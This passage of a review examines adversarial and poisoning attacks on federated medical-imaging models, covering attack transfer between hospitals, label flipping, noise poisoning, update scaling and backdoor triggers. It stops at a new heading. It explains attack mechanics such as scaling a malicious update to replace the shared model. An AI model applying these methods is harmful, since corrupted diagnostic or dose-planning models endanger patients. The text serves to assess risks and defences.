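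The method is also limited because the attacker prepared the pattern on the test images, and so needed to have them before training ended. The experiment doesn't show that the pattern would help with a scan taken after that. A dishonest hospital would have to attack later scans with ordinary PGD, which works on any image at any time.

### When the hospitals' copies differ

Many hospitals will want a model that suits their own patients and scanners, and this personalisation should make it harder for one hospital to craft images that fool the others. Kim and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare FedAvg with purely local training, in which clients share nothing, and with FedEM, a method for personalised federated learning. In FedEM, the clients train several shared models together and each client mixes them in its own proportions.

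| Training | Clean accuracy | Under insider's attack | Under outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Local only | 38% | 33% | 38% |

Local models resisted the attack almost completely, but their accuracy was very low even without it. FedEM is a compromise between accuracy and robustness, but the insider still cut its accuracy from 76% to 13%. How much accuracy FedEM gives up depends on the data. On the celebrity photographs, it was slightly more accurate than FedAvg, and its accuracy under attack was again 13%. The longer clients trained on their own data after federated learning, the fewer attacks transferred, but accuracy eventually fell.

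Personalisation also protects less against an attacker who controls several clients. When Kim and colleagues averaged the changes calculated on several clients' models, the attack on FedEM became more successful. This could matter when one hospital counts as several clients, as with the skin-lesion hospital whose three imaging systems made up half of a federation's clients.

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, tried to explain mathematically when attacks transfer. Let wₐ be the attacker's parameters, wᵥ the victim's and x′ an altered image. If the error changes only gradually as the parameters change, then for some constant c:

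|L(wₐ; x′) − L(wᵥ; x′)| ≤ c · ‖wₐ − wᵥ‖

The left side is the difference between the two models' errors on the altered image, and ‖wₐ − wᵥ‖ is the distance between their parameters. If the models are close, an image that causes a large error in one must cause a similar error in the other. Both hospitals start each round from the same global model, so the models' parameters can drift apart only during local training. That drift also has a limit, which depends on how much the hospitals' mixes of diagnoses differ.

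The argument is sound in outline, but it proves only that similar models share weaknesses. Different models may share them too. The printed formula also contains an error. It adds up the signed differences between hospitals in the proportion of cases with each diagnosis, and that sum is always zero. It should use absolute differences, as the experiments do. The derivation also assumes that a given diagnosis looks the same at every hospital. Real hospitals have different scanners and stains, so their models could differ more than their mix of diagnoses suggests.

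The experiments support the general idea. Xiong and colleagues trained federations of 10 or 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, using FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the global model. Attacks succeeded less often the further apart two clients' parameters were. The gap between the two models' errors also tended to grow with the difference between their label mixes, but the correlation was only moderate, at just over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets.

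The clients' models never differed enough to protect them from these attacks. With an ε of 8/255 (about 0.03) and 100 steps, the attacks reduced undefended models' accuracy to below 1%, whether the clients had similar or different data. Xiong and colleagues write that attacks were slightly less effective with different data, but they report every result only as "below 1%", which is too coarse to show a difference. These attacks used a smaller ε than the 0.05 in Darzi and colleagues' table and had more than enough steps to reach their limit. The experiments used photographs rather than scans, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is another reason not to treat 33% as the most a member could achieve.

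### If members couldn't see the model

A consortium might try to solve the problem by hiding the model from its members. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, argue that some systems already do this. Users of Google's phone keyboard, for example, take part in training but would have to break into the app to read the model. Participants still have their own training data, however, and Li and colleagues asked what an attacker could do with that alone.

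The attacker behaves honestly during training, then trains a substitute model on its own share of the data. With CIFAR-10 divided equally among 10 clients, one client achieved a transfer rate of over 60%, and two together reached 90%. The rate counts only images that both models originally classified correctly and that fooled the substitute once altered. With 100 clients, a single client had too little data, and its transfer rate was around 3%. The rate rose to 36% when the attacker started from a network pretrained on other photographs and added modified copies of its own images.

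Substitute models trained on the real training data worked better than those trained on other images from the same source, and those trained on a related set of photographs were ineffective. A participating hospital therefore has an advantage as an attacker even if it never sees the model's parameters.

Li and colleagues also found that transfer is harder with more clients, more uneven data and more clients in each average. In a hospital consortium, the uneven data would therefore make transfer harder, but the small number of clients would make it easier. Li and colleagues also report that federated models are more robust than centrally trained ones of equal clean accuracy. On photographs of 200 kinds of objects, where both models had 55% clean accuracy, a white-box attack reduced accuracy to 13.4% for the federated model and 3.7% for the central one. With the same type of network on CIFAR-10,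 both fell below 0.1%, so federated training can't be relied on for protection.

Hiding the model would also be harder in a hospital than on a phone. The training software has to load the parameters onto the hospital's computer, where an administrator has far more access than a phone user has to an app. A hospital that leaves the consortium keeps its training images and, unless the software prevented it from saving the model, the last copy it received.

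## Why do the type of image and the training set-up change how often attacks succeed?

Using the same network design and PGD settings, Darzi and colleagues changed 33% of the labels on meningioma scans and 82% on lymph-node tissue. They conclude that "domain-specific configurations can increase the attacker's success rate significantly", and suggest that the reasons include the texture and resolution of medical images, networks that are too large for the task, and hospitals' standardised data processing.

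The study measured the difference in success but inferred the reasons. Its experiments varied the dataset, ε and the step size, and changing the dataset changed many other things too. The tissue models trained on more images than the meningioma models, were less accurate on unaltered images, and used different data augmentation, with random flips but not the rotations applied to the MRI scans. The experiments also included no ordinary photographs, so they can't show that medical images are unusually easy to attack. Other studies provide better evidence on each proposed cause, though most of them trained their models centrally, on data in one place.

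### Medical images compared with photographs

The idea that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs goes back to *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019). They attacked networks that detect disease in retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. BIM and PGD attacks with an ε of 1/255, or one grey level, cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on all three image types. They write that attacks on everyday photographs often need more than eight grey levels.

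The figure for photographs comes from Kurakin and colleagues' experiments with targeted attacks, whereas the medical attacks were untargeted. Forcing a specific wrong label out of many is harder than causing any mistake. Untargeted attacks even become easier with more classes. When Ma and colleagues used FGSM with an ε of 0.3 grey levels on chest X-rays, the model's accuracy fell to 16% with two possible diagnoses, 10% with three and 3% with four. The eightfold gap may reflect the attacker's goal more than the type of image.

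Konz and Mazurowski (2024) made a fairer comparison in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They trained the same six networks on seven radiology datasets and four standard non-medical ones. Every task had two classes, all images were 224 × 224 pixels, and the training sets covered the same range of sizes, from 500 to 1,750 images. The medical models were still substantially more vulnerable.

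Their explanation is that medical images with different labels can look very similar. A small tumour changes the label of a breast MRI but few of its pixels, whereas a cat and a lorry differ almost everywhere. Konz and Mazurowski call this property label sharpness and estimate it from 1,000 images:

K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

Here xⱼ and xₖ are two images, and yⱼ and yₖ are their labels, 0 or 1. The numerator is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match, so K is 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. K was typically about 0.00025 for the radiology datasets and 0.0001 for the others, so the closest such pair was about 2.5 times closer in the radiology datasets.

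Suppose a model correctly classifies one image as healthy and another, at distance d, as diseased. If the first image gradually blends into the second, the model's classification must switch somewhere along the way. That point is at most d/2 from one of the two images, so changing that image by that amount is enough to fool the model, however good it is.

But attackers usually need far smaller changes than the difference between two patients' scans, so this limit can't be the whole explanation. Konz and Mazurowski found a correlation across 11 datasets, with robustness falling as label sharpness rose. The medical models also tended to perform worse on unaltered images, which may account for part of the gap. The seven radiology datasets contain X-rays, CT and MRI but no microscope slides, so the comparison doesn't explain why Darzi and colleagues found tissue images easier to attack.

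### Texture

Ma and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affected the network's error. The sensitive area was much larger on some medical images than on photographs. They suggest that rich biological texture makes the network react to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more places to interfere. They illustrate this explanation with a few example images and call it only a partial answer, since some photographs have complex textures too.

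Darzi and colleagues cite this work but give almost the opposite cause, limited texture diversity. Both explanations could be true, because a slide can be full of fine detail and still resemble every other slide. Testing the original explanation would require comparing smooth images with finely textured ones, whereas testing theirs would require comparing uniform collections of images with varied ones.

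In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a single noise pattern and added it to images of nine classes from bowel slides. The noise did less damage on smooth muscle, which looks dense and even, than on the other classes. This fits the idea that fine texture makes an image vulnerable, but the classes differ in more than texture. They inferred the cause from how the muscle looks and didn't vary the texture on its own.

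Fime and colleagues similarly attribute the fragility of their kidney-cell model to its reliance on fine cellular detail. After a single FGSM step with an ε of 0.01, their FedAvg models kept 74% of their original accuracy on CT images of organs, 34% on bowel tissue and 10% on kidney cells. This order fits their explanation, but the three tasks have different numbers of classes, and the kidney-cell model was already wrong on 41% of unaltered images.

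### Models too large for the task

Ma and colleagues consider oversized networks the most important cause. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network designed for large collections of photographs. Its internal representations of medical images were simple, which suggests that the task needed a much smaller network. The error also rose very steeply when they made small harmful changes to a medical image, but stayed fairly flat around photographs. They inferred that the spare capacity was the cause, but did not test whether a smaller network would have been more robust.

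Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared three networks that sort kidney cancers into three subtypes. ResNet-50 and BiT are convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small local patterns such as edges. BiT is the larger of the two and had more pre-training. The third is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. The table shows how often PGD changed the prediction on 450 image tiles:

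| ε | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.4% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.00075 | 34.7% | 33.8% | 7.3% |
| 0.0015 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that BiT was even more vulnerable than ResNet-50, but their results are mixed. Across five attack methods and the three smallest values of ε, BiT did worse in nine comparisons and better in five, with one tie. The ViT was by far the most robust despite its large number of parameters, so size alone can't explain vulnerability. The ViT's gradients were smaller than ResNet's, and it separated the cancer subtypes more clearly.

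The ViT's advantage has limited practical meaning. If black is 0 and white is 1, an ε of 0.0015 is less than half a grey level, so saving the altered tile in an ordinary image file would round every pixel back to its original value. An attacker would have to feed the numbers directly into the software or use a file format with finer gradations. At an ε of 0.1, where all the changes would survive, the ViT did hardly better than the others. The table has no results for the values in between, which most attacks on federated models use.

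Other results suggest that vision transformers can't be relied on in that range. The one Fime and colleagues used lost most of its accuracy on bowel tissue with an ε of 0.01. Wang and colleagues' noise pattern, which used a larger ε, cut the accuracy of a transformer-based pathology model from 97% to 12%.

### Shared pre-training

Most medical teams start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and adapt it to their own scans. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this shared starting point makes attacks transfer better from one model to another. The attacker couldn't see the target model and computed the changes to the images on a substitute.

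They measured performance by AUC, which for a two-class task is the chance that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In these tests, the target and the substitute had the same design and the same training images:

| Images | Pre-trained, no attack | Pre-trained, attacked | From scratch, no attack | From scratch, attacked |
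|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

Pre-training made attacks much more effective on retinal images and X-rays but less effective on tissue images. This matches how much pre-training helped on unaltered images, which was most for the retina and not at all for tissue. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that where pre-training helps, networks keep more of what they learned from photographs and so end up with similar weaknesses. The tissue result did not hold when the target model had only a tenth of the training images and the substitute used different ones. In that case, the attacked pre-trained model scored 0.73 and the one trained from scratch scored 0.78.

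Starting training from a public network matters mainly for outsiders, who can download the same network and prepare their attack on it. It makes little difference to a member of a FedAvg federation, who already has the model.

Foundation models, large networks that many teams use as a ready-made component, make it easier to attack a model without access to it. Wang and colleagues computed their noise pattern on one pathology foundation model, UNI2-h, and applied it unchanged to six others. Accuracy on bowel tissue fell from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-GigaPath. It also fell on two convolutional networks, even though UNI2-h is a transformer. The models probably share weaknesses because they learned similar features from pathology images, since their architectures differ. A consortium that builds on a public foundation model may therefore give outsiders some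 of the advantage a member would have.

These results are for small patches of tissue, but a diagnosis normally depends on a whole slide. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides, using a pattern computed on its own image encoder, the part that turns each patch into numbers. Overall accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. The drop was much larger for some questions, such as those on oestrogen-receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, where accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

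### Standardised preprocessing

Hospitals in a federation usually agree on how to resize scans and adjust their brightness or colour. Darzi and colleagues argue that this makes the hospitals' data more alike, which produces similar models, and that attacks transfer more easily between similar models. They cite earlier work to support this argument and didn't compare standardised with unstandardised data themselves.

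Bortsova and colleagues tested the role of similar data by splitting each dataset in two and training the substitute on the half that the target had never seen. For models trained from scratch, the target's AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on retinal images, from 0.48 to 0.56 on X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 on tissue. Both halves came from the same source and went through the same preprocessing, so a different set of patients was enough to weaken the attack. Li and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues also link transfer to differences between clients' data, but they studied photographs. None of these experiments changed only the preprocessing.

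The argument is also weaker for plain FedAvg than for separately trained models, because FedAvg gives every member the same final model. Preprocessing could still make a difference when a hospital uses the model, since the hospital's own way of resizing a scan may blur the attacker's changes before the scan reaches the model. But an attacker who knows the resizing procedure can allow for it.

Darzi and colleagues advise consortia to use diverse data and not to enforce uniform preprocessing. They warn that this may make the model less accurate or keep training from converging, so managers have to weigh security against performance. They give no figures for the gain in security or the loss in performance.

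Bortsova and colleagues report a similar trade-off with figures. They recommend avoiding standard components such as pre-training if performance doesn't suffer much. With about 39,000 retinal images, training from scratch lowered AUC on unaltered images from 0.94 to 0.86. With about 3,900, a more realistic number for many hospitals, AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.61. The model trained from scratch on the smaller dataset resisted the attacks almost completely but was barely useful.

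Deliberately varying preprocessing between hospitals looks like a poor trade-off for a small consortium. The hospitals' images already differ because of their scanners and stains, and adding more differences would probably make the shared model worse for every patient. The benefit has not been measured, and it would mostly disappear once an attacker learned how the target hospital prepares its images.

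### Image resolution

High-resolution scans should be easier to attack, because the effects of tiny changes to the pixels add up. Darzi and colleagues name resolution as one reason why attack success differs between MRI and pathology, but their MRI images were 100 × 100 pixels and their tissue images 96 × 96, and the slightly smaller tissue images were easier to attack.

Bortsova and colleagues used a wider range of image sizes. Under PGD with an ε of 0.02, AUC fell by 0.30 on retinal images of 512 × 512 pixels, by 0.18 on X-rays of 256 × 256 and by 0.31 on the smallest images, which were tissue images from the same public collection that Darzi and colleagues used. AUC therefore fell about as much on the smallest images as on the largest. Resolution also can't explain the gap Konz and Mazurowski found between medical and other images, since all their images were the same size.

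Resolution may still have an effect. These comparisons also changed the disease and the type of image, so isolating its effect would require training and attacking the same network on the same scans at several resolutions.

### Tuning ε and the step size

The same ε can produce changes that are nearly invisible on one type of image and obvious on another. Bortsova and colleagues compared altered images with the originals side by side. At an ε of 0.02, they could see the changes on X-rays but could barely see those on retinal and tissue images. They had scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, so their 0.02 corresponds to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fime and colleagues rescaled their pixels in a similar way, so their ε may also be half the stated value on the 0-to-1 scale.

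In Bortsova and colleagues' transfer tests, the changes to the images generally became visible before the attacks were highly effective, which complicates the claim that medical images are easy to attack. A type of image on which small changes do more damage isn't necessarily easier to attack, because those changes may also be easier to see.

Visibility is hard to measure. Fime and colleagues used a structural-similarity test with a threshold of 0.85. At an ε of 0.03, bowel tissue narrowly passed with 0.86 and kidney cells narrowly failed with 0.82. At an ε of 0.05, all three image types failed, with scores of 0.75 for CT, 0.70 for bowel tissue and 0.64 for kidney cells. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues instead asked a doctor, who didn't know which tiles they had altered, to look for noise on kidney cancer slides. The doctor's detection threshold was an ε of 0.19 for attacks on ResNet and 0.13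 for attacks on the ViT.

Those thresholds are rough because they come from one doctor who judged three tiles at different attack strengths. The similarity index compares each image with its original, which a doctor in a clinic wouldn't have. Bortsova and colleagues point out that there is no accepted similarity score below which people notice a change, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts. Until there is one, 0.05 is better understood as a warning level than as the point at which a pathologist would catch the attack.

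The best step size also depends on which model the attacker targets. Wang and colleagues found that larger steps always did more damage to the model used to compute the noise. Damage to other models peaked at a medium step size and then declined, probably because very large steps fit the noise too closely to the first model's peculiarities. Darzi and colleagues also found that medium steps transferred best.

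Tuning the attack to the type of image therefore raises the success rate, so Darzi and colleagues' claim is right in that narrow sense. But the effect of tuning also makes their comparison of image types less reliable. Their attack's steps were too small to reach ε, so the gap between 33% and 82% could reflect the attack settings as well as the images.

### When the training method reverses the ranking

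In their follow-up, Darzi and colleagues warn that findings from central training may not carry over to federated learning, but they include no centrally trained model for comparison. Fime and colleagues' results are a better reason for caution, because one change in the training set-up reversed their ranking of federated methods.

Fime and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches an image with the most similar of several text descriptions, one per diagnosis or tissue type. Five simulated hospitals adapted it to medical images over 50 rounds, with a different class dominating each hospital's data. The three datasets came from MedMNIST, a public collection, and showed organs on CT (11 classes), bowel tissue (9) and kidney cells (8). The study compared FedAvg, its variant FedProx and two methods that keep part of the model local to each hospital. FedPer keeps the final classification layer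 local, while FedBN does so with the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to suit local data.

In the main experiments, CLIP's image encoder was frozen, meaning that its parameters stayed as OpenAI had set them and the hospitals trained only a small part on top. In an additional test on organ CT, the hospitals trained the whole network. The table shows accuracy on organ CT, with PGD at an ε of 0.01 (weak) and 0.05 (strong):

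| Method | Frozen encoder, no attack | Frozen encoder, weak PGD | Whole network trained, weak PGD | Whole network trained, strong PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% | 77.0% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| FedProx | 76.1% | 5.6% | 89.4% | 74.8% |
| FedPer | 40.8% | 0.8% | 91.7% | 82.1% |
| FedBN | 72.9% | 2.8% | 96.4% | 89.3% |

With a frozen encoder, FedBN was far more fragile than FedAvg. The same was true on bowel tissue, where the weak attack left FedAvg with 37.8% accuracy and FedBN with 1.5%. On kidney cells, both accuracies were close to zero. All four methods in Fime and colleagues' study used the same encoder, so the gap between 77.0% and 2.8% must come from the parts that the hospitals trained. This contradicts their argument that any weakness found with a frozen encoder must lie in the encoder because the hospitals didn't change it.

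When the hospitals trained the whole network, FedBN came first and FedAvg last. Training with FedAvg had almost certainly failed, so its figures probably don't show the effect of an attack. Fime and colleagues report no clean accuracy for these models, but the weak attack's success rate against FedAvg was only 8.8%, and an attack that changes 8.8% of the labels can't lower accuracy by more than 8.8 percentage points. The model was therefore at most 14% accurate before the attack, while guessing among 11 classes would give about 9%.

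The improvement in FedBN is harder to dismiss, since a model can't keep 96.4% accuracy under attack unless it was accurate to begin with. FedProx and FedPer improved in the same way. But PGD's ten steps were too small to reach ε, even combined. Bortsova and colleagues recommend checking that an attack with many steps does more damage than one with a single step. Against FedBN, PGD did slightly less damage than the single-step FGSM, which left the model with 95.5% accuracy at the weak setting and 88.9% at the strong one. A properly tuned attack might have done much more damage.

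Fime and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from their two experiments. They conclude that local normalisation makes models more sensitive to attack when the encoder is frozen, but that FedBN improves robustness when the whole network is trained. Neither conclusion works as general advice. Training the whole network took about 4.2 times as long, so a consortium that chose FedBN for its robustness might then freeze the encoder to save computing time, and could end up with one of the most fragile models in the table. A consortium that avoided FedBN because of the frozen-encoder results might reject the method that would have suited its fully trained network best.

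Related evidence suggests that the choice of which parameters to train affects robustness. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) compares five ways of adapting medical foundation models that outline structures in scans. Degraded images reduced performance nearly twice as much with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, as with training the whole network. The images had faults that arise in practice rather than changes designed by an attacker, so the result may not hold for attacks, but it is consistent with the results for FedBN, FedPer and FedProx.

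## What can one hospital's poisoned data or updates do to the shared model?

Poisoning changes the shared model itself, and the server then sends the damaged version to every member. This differs from altering a scan after training, which fools a model that otherwise works. How much one hospital can change the model depends on whether it can send the server any update it likes or can only feed false data to training software that otherwise runs correctly.

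### False updates

FedAvg accepts updates of any size, so even a small hospital can reverse the direction of the shared model's update by sending a large enough false one. In the four-hospital example, hospital D is the smallest, with 10% of the scans, and its honest update of +0.6 brings the weighted mean to 0.94. If D sends −10 instead, the other three still contribute 0.88, but D contributes 0.1 × (−10) = −1.00, and the mean falls to −0.12.

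A larger hospital can do this with a less conspicuous update. If a hospital with weight p changes its update by d, the mean changes by p × d. Hospital A, with 40% of the scans, could therefore bring the mean to −0.12 by sending −1.65. That would be the only negative update of the four, but it would not be much larger in magnitude than the honest ones.

*Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (2022) tested false updates on photographs of skin lesions, with up to four of ten clients malicious. In one test, two clients sent random noise, a third multiplied its parameters by 100, and a fourth multiplied them by −0.5. Under plain averaging, if ten equally weighted hospitals hold nearly the same parameters, one that multiplies its own by 100 makes the average 10.9 times its proper size. One that multiplies them by −0.5 only shrinks the average to 85% of its proper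 size, so reversing the sign does little in a group of ten unless the attacker also makes the parameters larger.

### False data

An attacker who can reach only the image archive or the label file has less freedom than one who can alter the update directly. In a label-flipping attack, the hospital's software still trains normally, so its update stays within the range that ordinary training produces. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which proposes a defence against this attack, notes that limits on update size may miss it for that reason.

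Suppose for simplicity that flipping every label reverses the sign of a hospital's update. If hospital D flips its labels, it sends −0.6, the mean falls from 0.94 to 0.82, and training slows slightly. If hospital A does the same, the mean falls to 0.14 and training almost stops.

A hospital's weight in the average can understate its influence on how the model handles rare diseases. Suppose D has 10% of all scans but 30 of the consortium's 40 cases of a rare tumour. If it relabels those 30 as healthy, three-quarters of the tumour's training examples are wrong. The other hospitals still dominate the average, but they have only 10 cases from which the model can learn to recognise the tumour. Overall accuracy will hardly change because so few scans show it.

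Nobody outside the hospital can check its scans for false labels. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) calls this "federation opacity" and argues that it makes federated systems particularly vulnerable to poisoning. In centralised training, developers could at least check a sample of the scans.

### One noisy centre among four

Corrupted images can do as much harm as false labels. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed medical test. Its model turns a brain MRI into a synthetic CT scan for planning radiotherapy, which spares the patient a second scan and its radiation. CT values show how strongly tissue weakens X-rays, and planners use these values to calculate the dose. They are measured in Hounsfield units (HU), with air at −1,000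 and water at 0.

Four centres, A to D, trained the model together for 20 rounds. (These are not the hospitals A to D in the example.) Centre A had 15 patients, B had 14, C had 21 and D had 29. A fifth, Centre E, contributed 23 patients for testing only. The server used FedAvg, and the centres trained with FedProx's penalty.

In each experiment, one centre trained on corrupted MRI and CT scans:

corrupted scan = (1 − γ) · original + γ · noise

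The noise was random, with the same mean and spread as the original scan. The noise level γ was 10%, 50% or 100%, and at 100% none of the patient's anatomy was left in the image. Raggio and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the synthetic and the real CT. They also repeated every experiment with median aggregation, which takes the middle value of each parameter across the centres instead of the mean.

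Centre E gives the best overview because it took no part in training and has the most test patients. Without poisoning, the model's error there was 107 HU under FedAvg and 109 HU under the median.

| Poisoned centre | Share of patients | FedAvg, 10% noise | FedAvg, 50% | FedAvg, 100% | Median, 10% noise | Median, 50% | Median, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 111 | 122 | 192 | 111 | 116 | 115 |
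| B | 18% | 104 | 117 | 223 | 108 | 115 | 111 |
| C | 27% | 119 | 180 | 624 | 109 | 119 | 124 |
| D | 37% | 121 | 207 | 787 | 109 | 114 | 131 |

Pure noise at Centre D made the shared model useless. Centre A's error rose from 87 to 765 Hounsfield units (HU), about three-quarters of the difference between air and water. The errors at Centres B and C rose to 790 and 740 HU. With median aggregation, Centre A's error was 85 HU, about the same as without an attack.

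Raggio and colleagues attribute the greater damage from Centres C and D to their larger number of patients. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Centre D has about twice as many patients as Centre A, but its noise raised the error at Centre E by 680 HU, eight times as much as Centre A's noise did. Either the damage grows much faster than a centre's weight, or something else about the centres' data also matters.

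The median didn't undo all the damage. When Centre D sent pure noise, Centre C's error stayed at 127 HU, compared with 98 HU for an unpoisoned model trained with the median. Centre E also remained worse off in most of the experiments with 50% or 100% noise. The figures for individual training centres are rough because each centre kept only about a fifth of its patients for testing, which was just three people at Centre A.

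### Why 10% noise was hard to spot

At 50% and 100% noise, median aggregation produced a lower error than FedAvg in all 32 comparisons. At 10% noise, FedAvg did better in 5 of 16 comparisons, all with Centre A or B poisoned. Raggio and colleagues suggest that noise this weak looks like the ordinary differences between centres.

Those differences were large. Some centres had 1.5 tesla MRI scanners and others had 3 tesla ones. Centre A took its CT scans at a higher tube voltage than the rest, and the size of the image elements varied too. Even without an attack, the FedAvg model's error ranged from 69 HU at Centre D to 119 HU at Centre B, so a slightly unusual update from one centre is weak evidence of an attack. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* makes the same point about federated learning in health care generally.

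Error also varies between training runs without any poisoning. Two unpoisoned models that Raggio and colleagues trained for their privacy tests had errors of 101 and 102 HU at Centre E, while the unpoisoned model in the poisoning experiment had an error of 107 HU. Noise of 10% at Centre A or B changed the 107 HU error by only about 4 HU, and with the noise at B, the error fell. So the weak noise from these two small centres may have been harmless as well as hard to detect.

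The same noise at Centre C or D had a larger effect, raising the error by 12 to 13 HU at Centre E and by 13 to 16 HU at Centre B. This increase is visible next to a clean run, but a real consortium would not have one for comparison.

### How a small bias could reach the dose calculation

The 10% corruption adds random errors and also pulls every value a tenth of the way towards the mean of the whole scan, because the noise has that same mean. If the mean is −500 HU, as it might be when much of the picture is air, soft tissue at 40 HU becomes −14 HU on average, and dense bone at 1,000 HU becomes 850 HU. Random errors tend to cancel out over many training images, but this pull goes in the same direction every time. Averaging with updates from honest centres dilutes its effect but may not remove it.

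The resulting synthetic CT could show the right anatomy with slightly wrong HU values. Raggio and colleagues warn that routine quality checks mainly assess whether the anatomy is plausible, so these errors could pass into the dose calculation. A doctor looking at the scan can spot a tumour that a classifier has called healthy, but not a patch of brain that is 20 HU too low.

The mean absolute error ignores the direction of errors, so it is a poor measure of this danger. Errors that alternate between too high and too low partly cancel out along the path of a radiation beam, whereas a consistent bias adds up. Two models with the same mean absolute error could therefore lead to different doses. Raggio and colleagues didn't calculate doses, so their experiment shows how harm could reach patients but not how large it would be.

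### When the shared model generates images

Poisoned images can also ruin a model that generates medical images. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin and Li, 2022) studies models that produce artificial skin photographs and chest X-rays, which researchers can use as extra training data. In these models, one network, the generator, makes images, and another, the discriminator, classifies images as real or generated. The discriminator's feedback is used to train the generator to make more realistic images.

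Four clients held equal shares of a dataset of either 3,297 skin photographs or 5,856 X-rays. They shared their generators but not their discriminators. One client pasted the same small patch into the bottom right corner of all its training images but otherwise followed the procedure.

After 200 rounds, the shared generator produced distorted images that Jin and Li judged useless for diagnosis. The score for how much generated images differed visually from real ones rose from 0.67 to 1.04 for harmless skin lesions, with a 32 × 32 pixel patch in 256 × 256 images. Even a smaller patch, covering 0.4% of the image, visibly degraded the results.

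The damage spreads in three steps:

1. The attacker's discriminator learns to recognise real images by the patch alone, which is far easier than judging the anatomy.
2. Its generator then gets no useful feedback about skin or lungs, and its training goes wrong.
3. The server averages this generator with the other three, and every client starts the next round from the result.

Jin and Li call this a backdoor attack because it uses a trigger patch, but its effect is ordinary sabotage. The generator produces bad images all the time, without anyone presenting a trigger, so the damage is easy to notice.

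A compromised generator could do subtler harm by passing a backdoor on to classifiers that other people train with its images. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes this for diffusion models, a newer type of generator. The work did not involve medical images or federated learning, but it matters to hospitals that want to share artificial scans, because a hospital could receive the backdoor without joining the federation.

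### How a model learns a backdoor

To plant a backdoor in a classifier, an attacker trains it on two kinds of examples. Ordinary images keep their correct labels, and images with the trigger get the label the attacker wants. Training then reduces the sum of two errors:

total error = error on ordinary images + error on triggered images

One hospital can plant a backdoor in the shared model by training it to stay accurate in daily use but to let a trigger in the image override everything else. The network learns the trigger easily because it looks much the same every time, whereas tumours vary from patient to patient.

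Medical images can contain accidental triggers. Jin and Li show patch-like marks in public collections of skin photographs and images of the digestive tract. If such marks appear mostly with one diagnosis, a model could learn the same kind of shortcut without an attacker.

An attacker can be more selective in segmentation, where the model outlines structures in a scan, than in classification, where a poisoned example has a wrong label for the whole image. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), a study of segmentation outside medicine and without federated learning, explains that a segmentation backdoor needs to change the labels only in certain regions. In a medical version, the trigger might make the model leave out a tumour while it outlines every organ correctly. A tumour of 400 pixels makes up 0.6% of a 256 × 256 pixel image, so a score that counts correctly labelled pixels would barely fall,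 even on the triggered images.

### Why averaging may not remove it

If one of four hospitals plants a backdoor, training at the other three gives the model no direct push to unlearn it, because their images don't contain the trigger and so the backdoor causes no errors on them. Their training can still erase the backdoor as a side effect, when it changes the parameters the backdoor depends on.

The attacker's position also improves as training nears its end. The honest hospitals then have little left to correct, and their updates are small and roughly cancel out. Let w be the current global model, v the backdoored model the attacker wants everyone to have, and p the attacker's weight in the average. If the attacker multiplies its update by 1/p, the new global model is

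w′ ≈ w + p · (1/p) · (v − w) = v

To replace the shared model with its own in a single round, Hospital D, with a weight of 0.1, would have to multiply its update by 10, which a server that can see individual updates might notice. Hospital A would have to multiply its update by only 2.5. A hospital that takes part in every round can instead leave its update at normal size and build up the backdoor gradually.

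Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection*, used this kind of scaling with a trigger that is hard to see. They blended coarse features of another picture into the whole image while leaving the original shapes intact. On ISIC-2019, a collection of skin photographs and one of their three datasets, they aimed to make the model classify lesions with the trigger as melanocytic naevi, or common moles. They report that their method was more effective and harder to notice than existing attacks.

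Moles are the most common class in that collection, so a model biased towards them would also call many melanomas harmless. Measuring how often the model does this without the trigger would be a useful control. The federation was also unlike a hospital consortium, because it had 100 clients and 10 took part in each round.

### Backdoors in a medical vision-language model

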